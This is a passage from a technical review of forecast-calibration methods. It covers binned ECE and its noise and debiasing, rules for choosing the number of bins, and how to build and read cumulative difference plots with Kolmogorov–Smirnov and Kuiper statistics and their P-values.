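For a miscalibrated predictor, the limit becomes the integral of (r(s) − s)² + r(s)(1 − r(s))/ν(s). The first term is the miscalibration and the second is the noise. Miscalibration therefore usually raises the expected value, but it reduces the noise when the true frequencies are closer to 0 or 1 than the scores, because the outcomes then vary less than the scores imply. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which this reduction is larger than the miscalibration term, so with 10,000 forecasts and about 4,300 bins, their miscalibrated predictor has a lower average squared ECE than a calibrated one. They note that a different number of bins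 can avoid the problem.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned errors need "infinitely denser" observations than cumulative statistics. This is accurate only in the sense that the number of outcomes per bin must grow without limit if the bins are to become arbitrarily narrow and the noise is also to vanish. Their theorem assumes, as they state, that this number stays bounded over some range of scores, but analysts can easily avoid that condition. If the number of bins grows as the cube root of n, the number of forecasts, each bin's count grows as n^(2/3). A million forecasts in 100 bins give 10,000 outcomes per bin, and the expected squared ECE of a calibrated predictor falls to 0.000017, whose square root is 0.004.

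*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) supports this with an exact calculation. For n calibrated scores drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and sorted into m equal-width bins, the expected squared ECE is (m/6n)(1 − (1 − 1/m)^n). For any predictor, sampling changes the expected value by at most m/n, so this bias disappears with more data whenever m grows more slowly than n. "Infinitely denser" therefore describes the outcomes needed in each ever-narrower bin, not how many more forecasts a binned test would need to detect a particular fault.

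### Subtracting the noise

The noise floor also applies only to the uncorrected ECE. For each case i, let e_i = R_i − S_i be the outcome minus the score. The squared gap in a bin is

(R̄_j − S̄_j)² = (1/n_j²) · [ Σ e_i² + Σ e_i e_k ]

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different cases in the bin. The first sum is positive even when the predictor is calibrated, and it causes the bias. The products in the second sum average zero under calibration, because the errors are independent and each has mean zero. A *debiased* estimate drops the first sum and keeps the second.

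With two bins, the average squared gap for the ten forecasts is 0.0725 before correction and 0.022 after. With five bins, it is 0.05 before and −0.076 after. The true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate of it must sometimes fall below zero to average zero for calibrated predictors. With either number of bins, the ten forecasts show little sign of miscalibration after the expected noise is subtracted.

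Corrections of this kind came from weather forecasting (Bröcker, 2012; Ferro and Fricker, 2012). Kumar, Liang and Ma brought the idea to machine learning in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). They proved that, for predictors with a finite set of possible scores, the number of samples needed to estimate the calibration error grows with the square root of the number of bins if the estimate is debiased, and in proportion to the number of bins if it is not. Going from 25 bins to 100 would therefore require about twice as much data with the debiased estimate, instead of four times as much.

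Roelofs and colleagues compared the debiased estimate with their own method, which chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and increases the number until the average outcome falls from one bin to the next higher one, then uses the last number before the fall appeared. The method assumes that the true calibration function never falls, so any fall must be noise. It had the lowest bias on data imitating real, miscalibrated image classifiers, while the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated ones. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimate they tried, because most of the classifiers' scores were close to 1.

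The choice of estimate affected which recalibration method looked best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten image classifiers, using a fitted model of each classifier's calibration as the reference. Choosing by the standard ECE with 15 bins gave the same method as the reference for three classifiers, and choosing by their own estimate did so for seven. With either estimate, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 forecasts in their simulations, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10%.

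Lee and colleagues later extended the debiased estimate to predictors with continuous scores. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) refines it by dividing by n_j − 1 instead of n_j. A bin with n_j cases has n_j(n_j − 1) ordered pairs of different cases, so dividing their sum by n_j² makes the estimated squared miscalibration too small. The shortfall is about 6% with 16 cases and half with two. The refinement corrects only for noise, so errors in opposite directions within a bin still cancel.

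Chatterjee and Barber take the correction to its limit with a method they compare to using bins of two cases each. They sort the forecasts by score, multiply each error by the next one in the list, and divide the sum of the products by n. For the ten forecasts, the result is −0.092. For any fixed predictor with continuous scores, the estimate approaches the true average squared miscalibration as the data grow, even though each product involves only two outcomes. An estimate can therefore converge with a bounded number of outcomes per group, as long as the squared noise is kept out of the total.

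Chatterjee and Barber tested the neighbour-product estimate on four sentiment classifiers, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. As a reference, they used a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews. The neighbour-product estimate was substantially closer to the reference overall than the uncorrected squared ECE. With 20 reviews per bin, the uncorrected squared ECE was too high at every sample size, as the noise-floor theorem predicts. With ten bins, it worked well for two classifiers but inconsistently for the other two. When the number of bins was the square root of the sample size, it gradually approached the reference as the sample grew.

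All these corrections assume that outcomes are independent. If one storm determines many outcomes, the products of errors will tend to be positive even when the forecasts are calibrated, and the corrected estimate will still be too high.

### Testing needs a different number of bins from estimating

Detecting whether forecasts are miscalibrated is easier than estimating how large the miscalibration is at each score, and the best number of bins is different for the two tasks. Lee and colleagues derive the best number for detection with T-Cal, a test that rejects calibration when the debiased squared error is too large.

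Their rule depends on the smoothness s of the miscalibration. For s of at most 1, this means that the miscalibration at two scores a distance h apart can differ by at most a constant times h^s. With s = 1, the slope is limited, as in the cube-root calculation. A smaller s allows more abrupt changes. For yes-or-no events, the rule is

m = n^(2/(4s + 1)), rounded down

A rough calculation explains the exponent. When estimating the curve, the squared bias is about 1/m^(2s) and the noise is about m/n, which balance at m = n^(1/(2s + 1)), or n^(1/3) when s = 1. The test needs only the total of the debiased squared gaps. Debiasing makes each bin's noise average zero, so positive and negative errors partly cancel in the total, and its standard deviation is about √m/n. Balancing 1/m^(2s) against √m/n gives the rule above.

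With s = 1, the number of bins for the test grows as n^(2/5). Ignoring constants, 1,000 forecasts need about ten bins to estimate the curve and 15 to test for miscalibration, while a million forecasts need 100 and 251. The test can detect a calibration error of about 1/n^(2/5), which is 0.004 for a million forecasts, while the typical error in the estimated curve is about 0.01. The test can therefore detect miscalibration when the data are too noisy to show the shape of the curve. Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can reliably detect errors that shrink faster than 1/n^(2/5) for every miscalibration function of the given smoothness.

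In the T-Cal simulations, the true frequency oscillated around the diagonal, and T-Cal used more bins as the sample size grew. T-Cal missed the miscalibration less often than a test based on the ordinary ECE with a fixed number of bins, or a test that fits a logistic curve to the outcomes. The other two tests did not improve with more data, because the oscillations cancelled inside the fixed bins and the logistic curve was too simple to follow them. This setting favours T-Cal, since the researchers designed the oscillations to be hard to detect and chose the bins using their known smoothness.

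The smoothness is usually unknown, so Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive version that runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any of the tests does. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides the 5% among the tests. For 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts, the formula gives 24 tests, each with a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. The adaptive version loses a little sensitivity. The theoretical rejection thresholds can be too strict, so Lee and colleagues recommend setting them by simulating calibrated outcomes, as for consistency bars.

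### A maximum number of bins for a related problem

These growth rates leave out the constants that an analyst would need to choose the number of bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) calculates them for a related problem, the calibration of forecasts that give a whole distribution for a continuous quantity such as temperature. For each forecast, the *probability integral transform* is the probability it gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, these transforms are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The test counts how many fall in each of N equal bins and compares the counts with n/N, the count expected from n calibrated forecasts. Reliability diagrams for yes-or-no events compare average outcomes with average scores instead, so the paper's constants do not carry over to them.

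Kipnis's example has 5,000 forecasts. The density of the transforms is 1 + 0.2 cos(2π · 50v) instead of a constant 1, so it oscillates 50 times with an amplitude of 0.2. The average absolute distance from uniformity, ε, is 2 × 0.2/π, or about 0.127. The target is to keep the total error risk, which is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing the miscalibration, to at most 0.1.

For large samples, the strength of the evidence is about nε²/√(2N) standard deviations. It must be at least 3.29 for a total risk of 0.1, which allows at most 303 bins (N), or about 16 forecasts per bin. With four times as many bins, the evidence would be half as strong and the total risk would rise to about 0.41.

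Too few bins would hide the oscillations. With 50 bins, each would cover one complete cycle, so the excess and the shortfall would cancel exactly. They would also cancel with 100 bins, because each bin would run from a peak of the density to a trough or from a trough to a peak. With 200 bins, nothing would cancel, because the density would cross 1 only at bin boundaries. With 303 bins, about 96% of the distance from uniformity would remain. In this example, there is a comfortable range of bin counts between too few and too many.

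That range can disappear when the oscillations are smaller. The maximum number of bins is proportional to ε⁴, so halving the amplitude to 0.1 cuts it from 303 to 18. Each of the 18 bins would cover nearly three cycles, so most of the miscalibration would cancel within each bin. With 5,000 forecasts, no number of bins would both show the oscillations and meet the target risk.

### Drawing the diagram with several numbers of bins

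An analyst rarely knows the slope or smoothness of the calibration function in advance, so it helps to draw the diagram with several numbers of bins, such as 10, 20 and 40, with consistency bars on each. Doubling the number of equal-width bins keeps the old boundaries, so each coarse bin contains two finer ones. The gap in the coarse bin is the average of the two finer gaps, weighted by their counts, so large finer gaps of opposite sign can nearly cancel. When they do, the analyst can check whether the finer gaps are also large compared with their bars.

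Comparing the ECE across different numbers of bins also helps distinguish miscalibration from noise. For a calibrated predictor with 1,000 evenly spread scores, the ECE grows with the square root of the number of bins, doubling from about 0.03 with ten bins to 0.06 with 40. For the forecaster with r(s) = 0.25 + 0.5s, whose true calibration error is 0.125, it rises only from about 0.13 to 0.14. A nearly constant ECE suggests that real miscalibration outweighs the noise over that range, and that the result does not depend on one choice of boundaries.

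However, the diagrams all use the same outcomes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If events happened unusually often by chance among scores from 0.6 to 0.7, the excess would appear whether the diagram had 10, 20 or 40 bins. Searching the diagrams for a point outside its bar also raises the chance of a false alarm, unless the analyst allows for the number of comparisons, as T-Cal does.

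Agreement also can't rule out miscalibration that changes faster than the narrowest bins can show. In an example from Chatterjee and Barber, the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the score, completing 25 cycles over scores from 0.2 to 0.8. If that range is divided into five equal bins, each holds five whole cycles, and with 25 bins each holds one. With unlimited data, the points in both diagrams would lie on the diagonal, although every score is wrong by 0.2. With 50 bins, each would hold half a cycle, and the points would alternate between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the diagonal.

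## How a cumulative plot is built and how its slope is read

A cumulative plot, which Lane calls the cumulative difference plot, needs no bins. Tygert's method takes four steps:

1. Sort the forecasts from the lowest score to the highest, keeping each outcome with its score.
2. Subtract each score from its outcome, which gives R_j − S_j for the forecast with the jth lowest score.
3. For each rank k from 1 to n, add up the first k differences and divide by n to get the height C_k.
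4. Plot C_k against k/n, starting from C_0 = 0, and join the points with straight lines. On a second horizontal axis, mark the scores that go with the ranks.

In symbols,

C_k = (1/n) · Σ (R_j − S_j), summed over j = 1 to k

The horizontal position k/n is the share of forecasts in the sum so far, so at 0.3 the sum includes the lowest 30% of the scores.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, explain why a cumulative plot doesn't require grouping. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected number of events among all cases with scores up to z is the sum of those scores, whatever the value of z. All of these cases help to check the equality, so the analyst doesn't have to group cases with similar scores. The plot's height is also fairly precise. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that its standard deviation for n calibrated forecasts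 is at most 1/(2√n) at every rank, or about 0.016 when n is 1,000. Neighbouring cases matter only for estimating miscalibration near a particular score, which the reader gets from the slope.

### Why the slope is the miscalibration

From rank k − 1 to rank k, the plot moves 1/n to the right and (R_k − S_k)/n upwards. The slope of this step is therefore R_k − S_k. The outcome R_k has expected value r(S_k), so

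expected slope at rank k = r(S_k) − S_k

which is the miscalibration at that score.

One step reflects only one outcome, so a magnified plot is jagged even for a perfect forecaster. Readers need the slope over many steps, which is the slope of the secant line, the straight line joining two points of the plot. Between ranks a and b it is

(C_b − C_a) / ((b − a)/n) = average of R_j − S_j over ranks a + 1 to b

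Its expected value is the average miscalibration of the forecasts in that stretch.

The jaggedness looks different at low and high scores. At a score of 0.05, a calibrated forecaster's plot takes about 19 small steps down for every large step up. A gentle decline between two events is normal at such low scores and doesn't mean the scores are too high. Near 0.95 the pattern reverses, with long gentle climbs and occasional sharp drops.

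### Reading the shape

A flat stretch means the forecasts in it are calibrated on average. Where the plot rises, events happened more often than the scores implied, and where it falls, less often. A steady slope of −0.1 means the scores were too high by ten percentage points.

The plot's height at a given score is a poor guide to the forecasts there, because it includes every error at lower scores. Suppose the lowest 20% of a forecaster's scores are too low by 0.1 and the rest are right. The plot climbs to 0.02 over the first fifth of the axis and then stays near 0.02 to the right edge. Those later forecasts are calibrated, although the plot never returns to zero. Tygert points out that errors at lower scores shift the later part of the plot up or down without changing its slope. Starting the sum at some other rank would likewise move the whole plot by a constant and leave every slope unchanged.

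Only the height at the right-hand end, C_n, has a simple meaning by itself. It is the average outcome minus the average score, so it is near zero for any forecaster with global balance.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected height has a simple formula for each of these forecasters, where t is the share of forecasts in the sum:

| Forecaster | True frequency r(s) | Expected height | Shape |
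|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | s | 0 | Flat at zero |
| Scores too high throughout | 0.8s | −0.1t² | Falls more and more steeply, to −0.1 |
| Scores too extreme | 0.25 + 0.5s | 0.25t(1 − t) | Arch that reaches 0.0625 and returns to 0 |
| Scores too cautious | 3s² − 2s³ | −0.5t²(1 − t)² | Valley that reaches −0.031 and returns to 0 |

Miscalibration is worst where the plot is steepest, which for the arch in the table is at its two ends. At the top of the arch, the slope changes from positive to negative, so the forecasts there are about right, even though the plot is at its highest.

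Sadatsafavi and Petkau found an arch in the cumulative plot for a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. To make miscalibration likely, they fitted the model to only 500 patients from a clinical trial, then tested it on 23,034 others. The plot peaked at a predicted risk of 0.232, which estimates where the calibration function crosses the diagonal. On average, the model overestimated the risk by 0.086 above that point and underestimated it by 0.004 below.

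### The ten forecasts

The ten-forecast example needs only a running total of the differences, divided by ten.

| k/n | Score | Outcome minus score | Running total | Height C_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | +0.85 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | +0.65 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.55 | 1.75 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
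| 0.7 | 0.65 | +0.35 | 1.55 | 0.155 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.15 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The plot rises to 0.175 at the halfway point and ends at 0.10, the difference between the average outcome of 0.6 and the average score of 0.5. The secant slope is 0.175/0.5 = +0.35 over the first half and (0.10 − 0.175)/0.5 = −0.15 over the second. These slopes equal the gaps in the two-bin reliability diagram.

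### One plot for every choice of bins

A bin that holds ranks a + 1 to b has a gap of R̄ − S̄, which is the average of R_j − S_j over those ranks. The secant slope between a and b is the same average, so the two match. For five bins, the heights at the boundaries are 0, 0.08, 0.12, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10. Dividing each change in height by the bin width of 0.2 gives +0.40, +0.20, 0, −0.20 and +0.10, which are the gaps in the five-bin diagram.

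One cumulative plot therefore contains the gaps from every binned diagram of the same data, whether the bins have equal widths, equal counts or neither, as long as each bin groups neighbouring scores. Redrawing a diagram exactly also requires each bin's average score, which a reader can only estimate from the score axis.

The usual ECE has a simple meaning on the plot too. It multiplies the size of each gap by the bin's share of the forecasts, which is the bin's width on the horizontal axis. Slope times width is the change in height, so

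ECE = sum over the bins of |C_b − C_a|

For the ten forecasts, the ECE is 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.25 with two bins and 0.08 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.18 with five. With one forecast per bin, it is the sum of all the plot's rises and falls, which is 0.42. Adding a boundary can't reduce the ECE, because it splits one change in height into two, and the sizes of those two changes add up to at least the size of the original. Going from two bins to five lowered the ECE only because it removed the boundary at the halfway point, where the plot peaks.

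The identity also means that a secant's slope is exactly as noisy as the estimate from the matching bin. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues say that cumulative methods impose no explicit trade-off between noise and resolution. This is true of drawing the plot, which requires no settings, but estimating miscalibration from a short stretch still gives a noisy answer. The plot's advantage is that a reader can try many stretches, long and short, on a single graph.

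### The triangle at the origin

To show how much of the movement could be noise, Tygert draws a small triangle on the vertical axis at the origin. Its height comes from the standard deviation of C_n for a calibrated forecaster:

σ = (1/n) · √(Σ S_j(1 − S_j)), summed over all n forecasts

In the 2020 version, the triangle extends one σ above zero. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) doubles this to 2σ above zero and 2σ below, so the triangle measures 4σ from tip to tip. Sadatsafavi and Petkau use one σ. Readers need to know which version a plot uses before they judge it against its triangle.

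For evenly spread scores, σ is about 0.041 with 100 forecasts, 0.013 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. The expected arch of 0.0625 for the too-extreme forecaster in the table of shapes is thus 1.5σ high with 100 forecasts and about 15σ with 10,000. In the ten-forecast example, σ is √1.675/10, or 0.129. The peak of 0.175 is only 1.35σ above zero, so chance could easily produce the climb and fall.

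Tygert (2021), in *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations*, treats the larger triangle as a guide to significance at around the 95% level. That level applies to a single rank chosen in advance. A calibrated forecaster's plot can go beyond 2σ at any rank, and with a large sample it does so somewhere about 9% of the time. The triangle also assumes independent outcomes. If outcomes came in identical clusters of five, as in the earlier rain example, the triangle would be less than half as tall as it should be.

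### Random walks that seem to drift

If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes are independent, each step averages zero whatever came before, so the plot is a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. It can still stay away from zero for long stretches, because an early run of unexpected events raises every later height and later steps don't tend to cancel the rise. With a large number of evenly spread scores, a calibrated forecaster's plot has a one in two chance of never touching zero in its right-hand half.

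Such walks often have stretches that look like trends. Tygert warns readers to "avoid hallucination of minor miscalibrations" and to trust long, steep stretches most. The noise in a slope shrinks as the stretch gets longer. Near a score of 0.5, a slope of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero over 100 forecasts and four over 400. Two standard errors is weak evidence of miscalibration if the reader chose the steepest stretch after seeing the plot.

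The vertical scale can also mislead. Plotting software usually stretches the axis to fit the data, so random variation can fill the panel as fully as serious miscalibration. In one of Tygert's simulations, the plot for 10,000 calibrated forecasts stayed within 0.003 of zero, while the plot for a miscalibrated forecaster with the same scores reached 0.178. The triangle shows the difference, because it is large relative to the first plot and tiny relative to the second.

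### What the rank axis does to the scores

The horizontal axis shows ranks, so each forecast gets the same width, and a range of scores takes up more of the axis the more forecasts it contains. The marks on the score axis are therefore unevenly spaced. In a synthetic data set that Tygert made densest around a score of 0.25, the scores from 0.20 to 0.25 take up as much of the axis as those from 0.46 to 0.64.

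Plotting the sum against the score instead of the rank would make the slope depend on how many scores fall in each range, as well as on their average error. In the earlier example of 1,000 scores that cluster near 0, 316 lie below 0.1 and 51 lie above 0.9. Suppose the scores in both ranges are too low by 0.02 on average. The sum would rise by about 0.006 across the lower range and 0.001 across the upper one. Each range covers a tenth of the score scale, so on a score axis the slopes would be about 0.06 and 0.01, and the lower scores would look six times worse. On the rank axis, the ranges are 0.316 and 0.051 wide, so both slopes equal the average error of 0.02.

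The horizontal axis of a cumulative plot shows rank, so the scores a predictor gives most often take up the most space. Tygert's 2021 paper on subpopulations includes a plot for an image classifier tested on 1.28 million pictures, where each score is the predicted probability that the classifier's top answer is right. A third of the scores are at least 0.97, and they fill a third of the plot, where the curve is nearly flat. On a reliability diagram, they would all fall within the last 3% of the horizontal axis.

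The drawback of a rank axis is that rare scores get very little room, even when they matter most. In the heart attack study, the reported averages imply that only about 6% of patients had a predicted risk above 0.232. The whole overestimate of their risk would appear as a short, steep drop at the right-hand edge.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau instead give each forecast a width on the horizontal axis proportional to its variance, s(1 − s), so for a calibrated forecaster the noise builds up at the same rate along the whole axis. The same high-risk patients take up a quarter of this plot. They also divide the running total by its standard deviation instead of by n, so the one-σ triangle always has a height of 1. The drawback is that the slope no longer equals the miscalibration but is proportional to (r(s) − s)/(s(1 − s)), so an error of 0.03 looks about five times steeper at a score of 0.05 than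 at 0.5.

An analyst can also redraw the plot for a limited range of scores. Tygert does this for the lowest scores in several examples and recalculates the triangle from only the forecasts shown.

### When some cases count more than others

In many surveys, each response stands for a different number of people, so the analyst gives it a weight W. Tygert (2023), in *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation*, sets out the weighted version of the plot. Its height after k cases is

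(Σ W_j(R_j − S_j), over the first k cases) / (Σ W_j, over all n)

and its horizontal position is the first k cases' share of the total weight. A case with weight W_k moves the plot up by W_k(R_k − S_k) and to the right by W_k, both divided by the total weight. The weight cancels in the slope, which is still R_k − S_k for one case. Over a longer stretch, the slope is the weighted average miscalibration.

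A very heavy case appears as a long straight segment, because the plot has no other points within that case's width. Tygert simulated 2,500 cases, one of which had 50 times the weight of each of the others. That case took up about 2% of the axis and produced a visible jump, but the slopes elsewhere did not change. Marking equal intervals of rank along the top of the plot also helps show where the weights are large, because the marks are farther apart there.

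Unequal weights add noise, so the triangle has to grow. Its σ becomes

√(Σ W_j² S_j(1 − S_j)) / Σ W_j

If every outcome in Tygert's simulated example were equally variable, the one heavily weighted case would make the triangle about 40% taller than with equal weights. The data would then give only as much precision as about 1,300 equally weighted cases.

### Tied scores

Many forecasters give the same score to more than one case, and sorting by score doesn't determine the order of tied cases. Their order affects the plot's path within the tied group but not its height at either end, because the sum over the whole group is the same in any order.

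Suppose all 100 forecasts are 80% and the event occurs in 75 cases. If the file lists those 75 cases first, the plot rises to 75 × 0.2/100 = 0.15 and then falls to −0.05. The peak is almost four standard deviations above zero and comes entirely from the order of the file. Sorting tied cases by outcome made some versions of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test unreliable for the same reason.

One remedy is to put tied cases in random order. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues do this by shifting each score at random by about one part in a hundred million. Every outcome still appears on the plot, but the path changes slightly with the random order.

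Tygert's 2023 paper proposes pooling as an alternative. The analyst replaces each group of tied cases with a single case that has the group's average outcome and total weight. The 100 forecasts of 80% become one straight line with a slope of −0.05. Pooling involves no randomness, so analysts with the same data will draw the same plot. It hides the individual outcomes within each group, but for calibration it leaves the heights at the group boundaries unchanged. The triangle's height also stays the same, as long as its formula uses the variance of the group's average rather than that of a single outcome.

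Tygert considers both methods good, with no substantial drawbacks. The 2023 paper applies them to census data. Each plot compares households in one Californian county with households statewide at the same income. In Los Angeles County, pooling reduced 35,364 households to 5,587 distinct incomes. The vertical range of the plot changed by about 7% there, and by 5% to 6% in two smaller counties.

Pooling can never increase the range of a calibration plot, because it removes points without moving the others. But the range increased in two of the three counties, probably because the statewide average at each income is itself an estimate, and pooling changes which households go into it.

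### Where the plot came from

The cumulative plot draws on the much older idea of comparing probability distributions through their cumulative functions. Kolmogorov did this in 1933 and Smirnov in 1939, and Kuiper refined the approach in 1962. Their statistics became the standard summaries of a cumulative plot.

In the 1990s, statisticians applied cumulative sums to regression, which estimates how an average outcome depends on another variable. Delgado (1993), Diebolt (1995) and Stute (1997) studied sums of residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values, taken in order of that variable. The sum behaves like a random walk if the regression curve is right, but residuals of the same sign build up if the curve is wrong over some range. Checking calibration is the special case in which the variable is the score and the curve being tested is r(s) = s. *Goodness-of-fit Testing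 in Linear Regression Models* (2019) also cites a 1992 paper by Royston on using cumulative sums in logistic regression.

Tygert credits several forecasting researchers with similar graphs, including Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery in 2007 and Wilks in a textbook on atmospheric statistics. In 2020, Tygert added the emphasis on slope, arguing that people can judge a slope by eye even when the height of the line means nothing.

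A related graph plots forecasts and outcomes as two separate curves. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) does this with the cumulative accuracy profile, which sorts cases by predicted risk and plots the running share of all events. A second curve plots the running share of the total predicted probability. The slope of the first curve times the overall event rate gives the observed frequency, and the slope of the second times the average predicted probability gives the forecast.

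Both curves are rescaled to end at 1, so they can coincide even when every score is twice what it should be. Calibration also requires the average score to equal the event rate. Tygert's plot subtracts the running totals without rescaling them first, so doubled scores would produce a downward slope. Subtracting also makes small differences easier to see. For the too-extreme forecaster in the table of shapes, both running totals end near 0.5, while the expected gap between them never exceeds 0.0625.

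Medical statisticians have since adopted the method. Sadatsafavi and Petkau recommend cumulative plots alongside ordinary calibration plots for clinical risk models. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) extends the method from predicted risks to predictions of how much a treatment will change a patient's outcome.

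## Summary numbers and significance tests from the cumulative plot

Two numbers summarise how far a cumulative plot moves. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the plot's greatest distance from zero. The *Kuiper statistic* is the height of its highest point minus the height of its lowest.

Kolmogorov–Smirnov = max |C_k|, over k = 1 to n

Kuiper = max C_k − min C_k, over k = 0 to n

The Kuiper statistic includes the starting height, C_0 = 0. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the two statistics ECCE-MAD and ECCE-R, after the maximum absolute deviation and the range of the cumulative calibration error.

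The plot of the ten forecasts peaks at 0.175, and its lowest point is −0.005, just after the first forecast. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is therefore 0.175 and the Kuiper statistic is 0.18.

### The range of scores with the largest total error

Between ranks a and b, the plot's height changes by the sum of outcome minus score over the forecasts in between, divided by n. The largest such change, up or down, is the difference between the highest and lowest points. So

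Kuiper = max |Σ (R_j − S_j)| / n, over all unbroken ranges of scores

The range of forecasts whose errors have the largest total lies between the plot's lowest and highest points. For the ten forecasts, this range runs from 0.15 to 0.45. The four errors in it are +0.85, −0.25, +0.65 and +0.55, which add up to 1.80. Dividing by ten, the number of forecasts, gives 0.18.

Tygert explains in *Kuiper's metric of calibration* that using the worst range limits how much positive and negative errors cancel. The errors over all ten forecasts sum to only 1.00 because the later ones cancel some of the earlier ones.

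The Kuiper statistic is a total, so it depends on both the size of the error and the share of forecasts affected. A value of 0.02 could mean that every score is too low by 0.02, or that a tenth of the scores are too low by 0.2 and the rest are right. Dividing the statistic by the share of forecasts in the worst range gives the average miscalibration there, which is 0.18/0.4 = 0.45 for the ten forecasts. This average tends to overstate the miscalibration, because the worst range is the one where chance and miscalibration together produced the largest total.

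### When errors of opposite sign follow each other

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is also a largest total, but only over ranges that start at the lowest score, so errors at low scores can hide errors of the opposite sign at higher scores.

Suppose the middle half of a forecaster's scores are too high by 0.1 and the rest are right. With enough data, the plot falls by 0.05 across the middle and then stays level, so the Kuiper and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics are both 0.05. Now suppose the lowest and highest quarters are also wrong, with scores too low by 0.1. The plot rises to 0.025, falls to −0.025 and returns to zero. The Kuiper statistic is still 0.05, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic halves to 0.025, even though twice as many scores are wrong.

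The Kuiper statistic can't be smaller than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, because the plot starts at zero, and it can't be more than twice as large. Tygert considers it modestly preferable because it does not depend on where the sum starts. Shifting the whole plot up or down does not change the difference between its highest and lowest points. Kuiper's original test, which compares two probability distributions, has a similar advantage. *Fixed-Point Algorithms for Solving the Critical Value and Upper Tail Quantile* (2023) describes that test as equally sensitive in the tails and at the median.

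Researchers disagree about whether the Kuiper or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is easier to interpret. *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) favours Kuiper because it is the total difference over the range where that total is largest in absolute value, and says the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has no such intuitive meaning. Sadatsafavi and Petkau prefer Kolmogorov–Smirnov for clinical models because, when the plot forms a single arch, the statistic is the height of the peak, and the peak marks where the errors change sign. When the plot rises and falls several times, the Kuiper statistic is the safer summary.

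### Why the plot approaches Brownian motion

Even a calibrated forecaster's plot wanders by chance, so both statistics are positive. To judge whether their values suggest miscalibration, we need to know how far a calibrated forecaster's plot would usually wander.

The natural scale is the σ used for the triangle at the origin. It is the standard deviation of C_n for calibrated forecasts and independent outcomes, found by adding the variances of the separate errors:

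σ = √(Σ S_j(1 − S_j)) / n

Sadatsafavi and Petkau rescale the plot by dividing every height by σ and placing each point at horizontal position t_k, the share of the total variance that comes from the first k forecasts. Under the same conditions, the rescaled height at each point has mean zero and variance t_k, and its changes over separate stretches are independent. When a stretch contains many forecasts, its change is also approximately normal, by the central limit theorem.

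*Brownian motion* is a continuous random path W(t) that starts at zero and whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval. Tygert uses theorems by Diebolt and Stute to show that both statistics, divided by σ, approach the corresponding measurements of Brownian motion as n grows. The theorems require that no single forecast contributes more than a vanishing share of the total variance. Moving the points sideways does not change their heights, so an analyst can read the statistics from an ordinary plot with ranks on the horizontal axis.

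The greatest distance of Brownian motion W from zero, for t between 0 and 1, averages √(π/2), or about 1.25. The highest point of the path has the same distribution as |W(1)|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. By symmetry, the lowest point averages about −0.80, so the range (the highest point minus the lowest) averages about 1.60.

With 10,000 evenly spread scores, σ is about 0.0041. A calibrated forecaster would then average about 0.005 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and about 0.0065 on the Kuiper statistic. With a million forecasts, both averages would be ten times smaller. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, as the number of forecasts grows, the two statistics approach zero for a calibrated forecaster and stay above some positive value for a miscalibrated one.

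### From the ratio to a P-value

Tygert's 2023 paper gives a formula for the P-value of each statistic, based on work by Feller in 1951 and by Darling and Siegert in 1953. The probability that the range of Brownian motion is below x is

F(x) = Σ [8/x² + 8/((2k − 1)²π²)] · exp(−(2k − 1)²π²/(2x²)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

and the probability that its greatest distance from zero is below x is

D(x) = (4/π) · Σ [(−1)^(k−1)/(2k − 1)] · exp(−(2k − 1)²π²/(8x²)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

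The P-value is 1 − F(Kuiper/σ) for the Kuiper statistic and 1 − D(Kolmogorov–Smirnov/σ) for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The series for F and D converge quickly. At x = 2.5, the first term of F(x) is 0.949 and the second adds 0.001.

| Statistic divided by σ | P-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | P-value, Kuiper |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 2.0 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
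| 3.0 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

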